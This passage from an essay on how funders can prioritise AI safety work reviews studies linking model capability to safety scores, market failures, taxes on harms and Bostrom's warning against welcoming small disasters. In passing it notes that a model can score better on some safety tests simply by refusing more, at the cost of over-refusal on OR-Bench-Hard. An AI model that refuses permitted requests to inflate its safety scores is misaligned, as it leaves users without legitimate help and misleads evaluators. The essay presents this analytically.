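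Later studies have mostly found weaker links between how capable models are and how safely they behave. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models tend to take dangerous actions, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability. This supports its conclusion that making models more capable doesn't by itself make them safer.

An AI agent can also appear safe in a test because it is incompetent. If it can't operate a phone, it may never get far enough to do harm. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) studied this problem with eight models that use phones. General capability had a correlation of 0.91 with one of its measures but only 0.24 with its measure of conditional safety. With so few models, the second figure is very imprecise. By the usual approximation, it is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8.

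The results also depend on which models are compared. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a correlation of −0.45 between capability and its misalignment measure in 21 models, but only −0.16 in an expanded group of 40. Among models from the same organisation, the correlation was positive for some organisations and negative for others, and averaged near zero. Models from different organisations sometimes had similar capability but different safety scores. This suggests that developers can change safety without changing capability much, though it doesn't identify which decisions made the difference.

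Safety is also probably not a single quantity. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) compared 134 models on eight safety tests and found that the tests measured three separate abilities, which together explained 77 per cent of the variation, compared with 47 per cent for a single ability. One ability was how strictly a model refuses requests. Stricter models did better on several tests but worse on OR-Bench-Hard, so a developer could raise some safety scores and lower another just by making a model refuse more often.

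*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) found a similar result with 56 tests. Capability tests with the same label ranked models consistently, but safety tests with the same label did not. A funder therefore has to estimate protection against a specific danger, such as AI help with biological weapons, using a test that measures that danger. The funder should not count a general improvement in "AI safety" as six months of protection.

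### What markets leave unfunded

Companies already pay for some kinds of safety, so a funder needs to know which kinds they won't pay for. Nielsen argues that markets supply safety well when a danger is immediate and its victims are obviously the customers. Sales of the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, never recovered after several crashes, and other manufacturers learned to build safer planes. Markets do much worse when harm is slow, hard to measure or spread over many people who didn't buy the product.

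Early refrigerators used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people, so manufacturers switched to chemicals called CFCs. These were safer for the owner but damaged the ozone layer, and scientists took decades to understand the problem. Governments eventually agreed to replace them. Nielsen notes that Du Pont, the largest manufacturer of CFCs, supported the change after some hesitation. It had started looking for substitutes more than a decade earlier and expected to sell them. Research on a safer method can therefore make a later restriction easier to pass by giving a powerful company less reason to oppose it.

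Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million, would earn a company $4 million in extra sales and would prevent $30 million of expected harm to the public. The company won't build it, although society would gain a lot. A funder who contributes a little over $6 million could make it worthwhile for the company. If the safeguard would instead earn the company $12 million, the company would probably build it anyway, and the same grant would mostly increase its profits.

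AI safety work that companies will pay for can also bring the danger closer. Nielsen argues that making models behave well attracts customers, whose money pays for more powerful models. A grant for such work may add little protection, because a company would have done it anyway, and if the grant gets the work done sooner, it also hastens the danger. He concludes that technical work to align AI is "at most a small part" of the problem and, on its own, likely to accelerate it. His conclusion is too broad, because methods for finding hidden dangers may delay a product instead of helping to sell it. But his argument gives charities a strong reason to ask, before funding a project, whether a company would pay for it.

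Governments could instead tax developers for the harm their technologies might do to others, but it is hard to decide how much. Nielsen points out that the US government valued the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide at roughly $50 under Obama, less than $10 under Trump and more than $200 under Biden. The danger from an AI system would be much harder to price, and a tax would also fall on harmless users. He still thinks narrow versions are worth trying, such as a tax on security flaws.

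Another idea is to help people pay for protection together. One tool Nielsen lists is the dominant assurance contract. People pledge money to a shared project and pay only if enough others pledge too. If too few do, the organiser pays a small bonus to those who pledged, so they have a reason to sign up even if they expect the project to fail. This could help when many people want the same protection but each waits for someone else to fund it.

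### Causing harm in the hope of a useful reaction

Bostrom warns in *Superintelligence* about "second-guessing", which means backing a harmful step in the hope that others will react usefully. One example is the argument that a large research effort on superintelligence should start early because society will prepare only once it sees the danger. Someone might similarly welcome a small disaster because it could frighten governments into preventing a large one.

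Such an argument is occasionally correct, but it needs much better evidence than its supporters usually have, because the harm is fairly certain while the benefit depends on predicting politics. If a step raises the risk by 3 points and the hoped-for reaction would lower it by 10, the step is worthwhile only if the chance of that reaction is above 30 per cent. If there is also a 20 per cent chance that people will react by racing, which adds 10 points, the chance of the useful reaction must be above 50 per cent.

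Past alarms have led to very different reactions. After Sputnik, the United States spent more on rockets and missiles. The attack on Hugging Face in 2026 made OpenAI and Amodei more cautious, but it didn't persuade Trump to slow AI down. A strategist who had allowed such an attack to change American policy would have been responsible for the damage and might still have failed to change the policy.

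Second-guessing also makes almost any project easy to rationalise, because someone can always imagine a useful reaction to it. If such a plan becomes known, people will have good reason to distrust its makers' later warnings.

People can prepare to respond to an accident without causing one. Nielsen observes that the worse humanity has expected a danger to be, the better it has responded, as with the treaties on nuclear weapons and the ozone layer. Researchers can publish evidence of a danger, and officials can draft a law, train inspectors and agree on who would be in charge. If an accident happens anyway, a government with a few weeks of public attention can use a plan that already exists.
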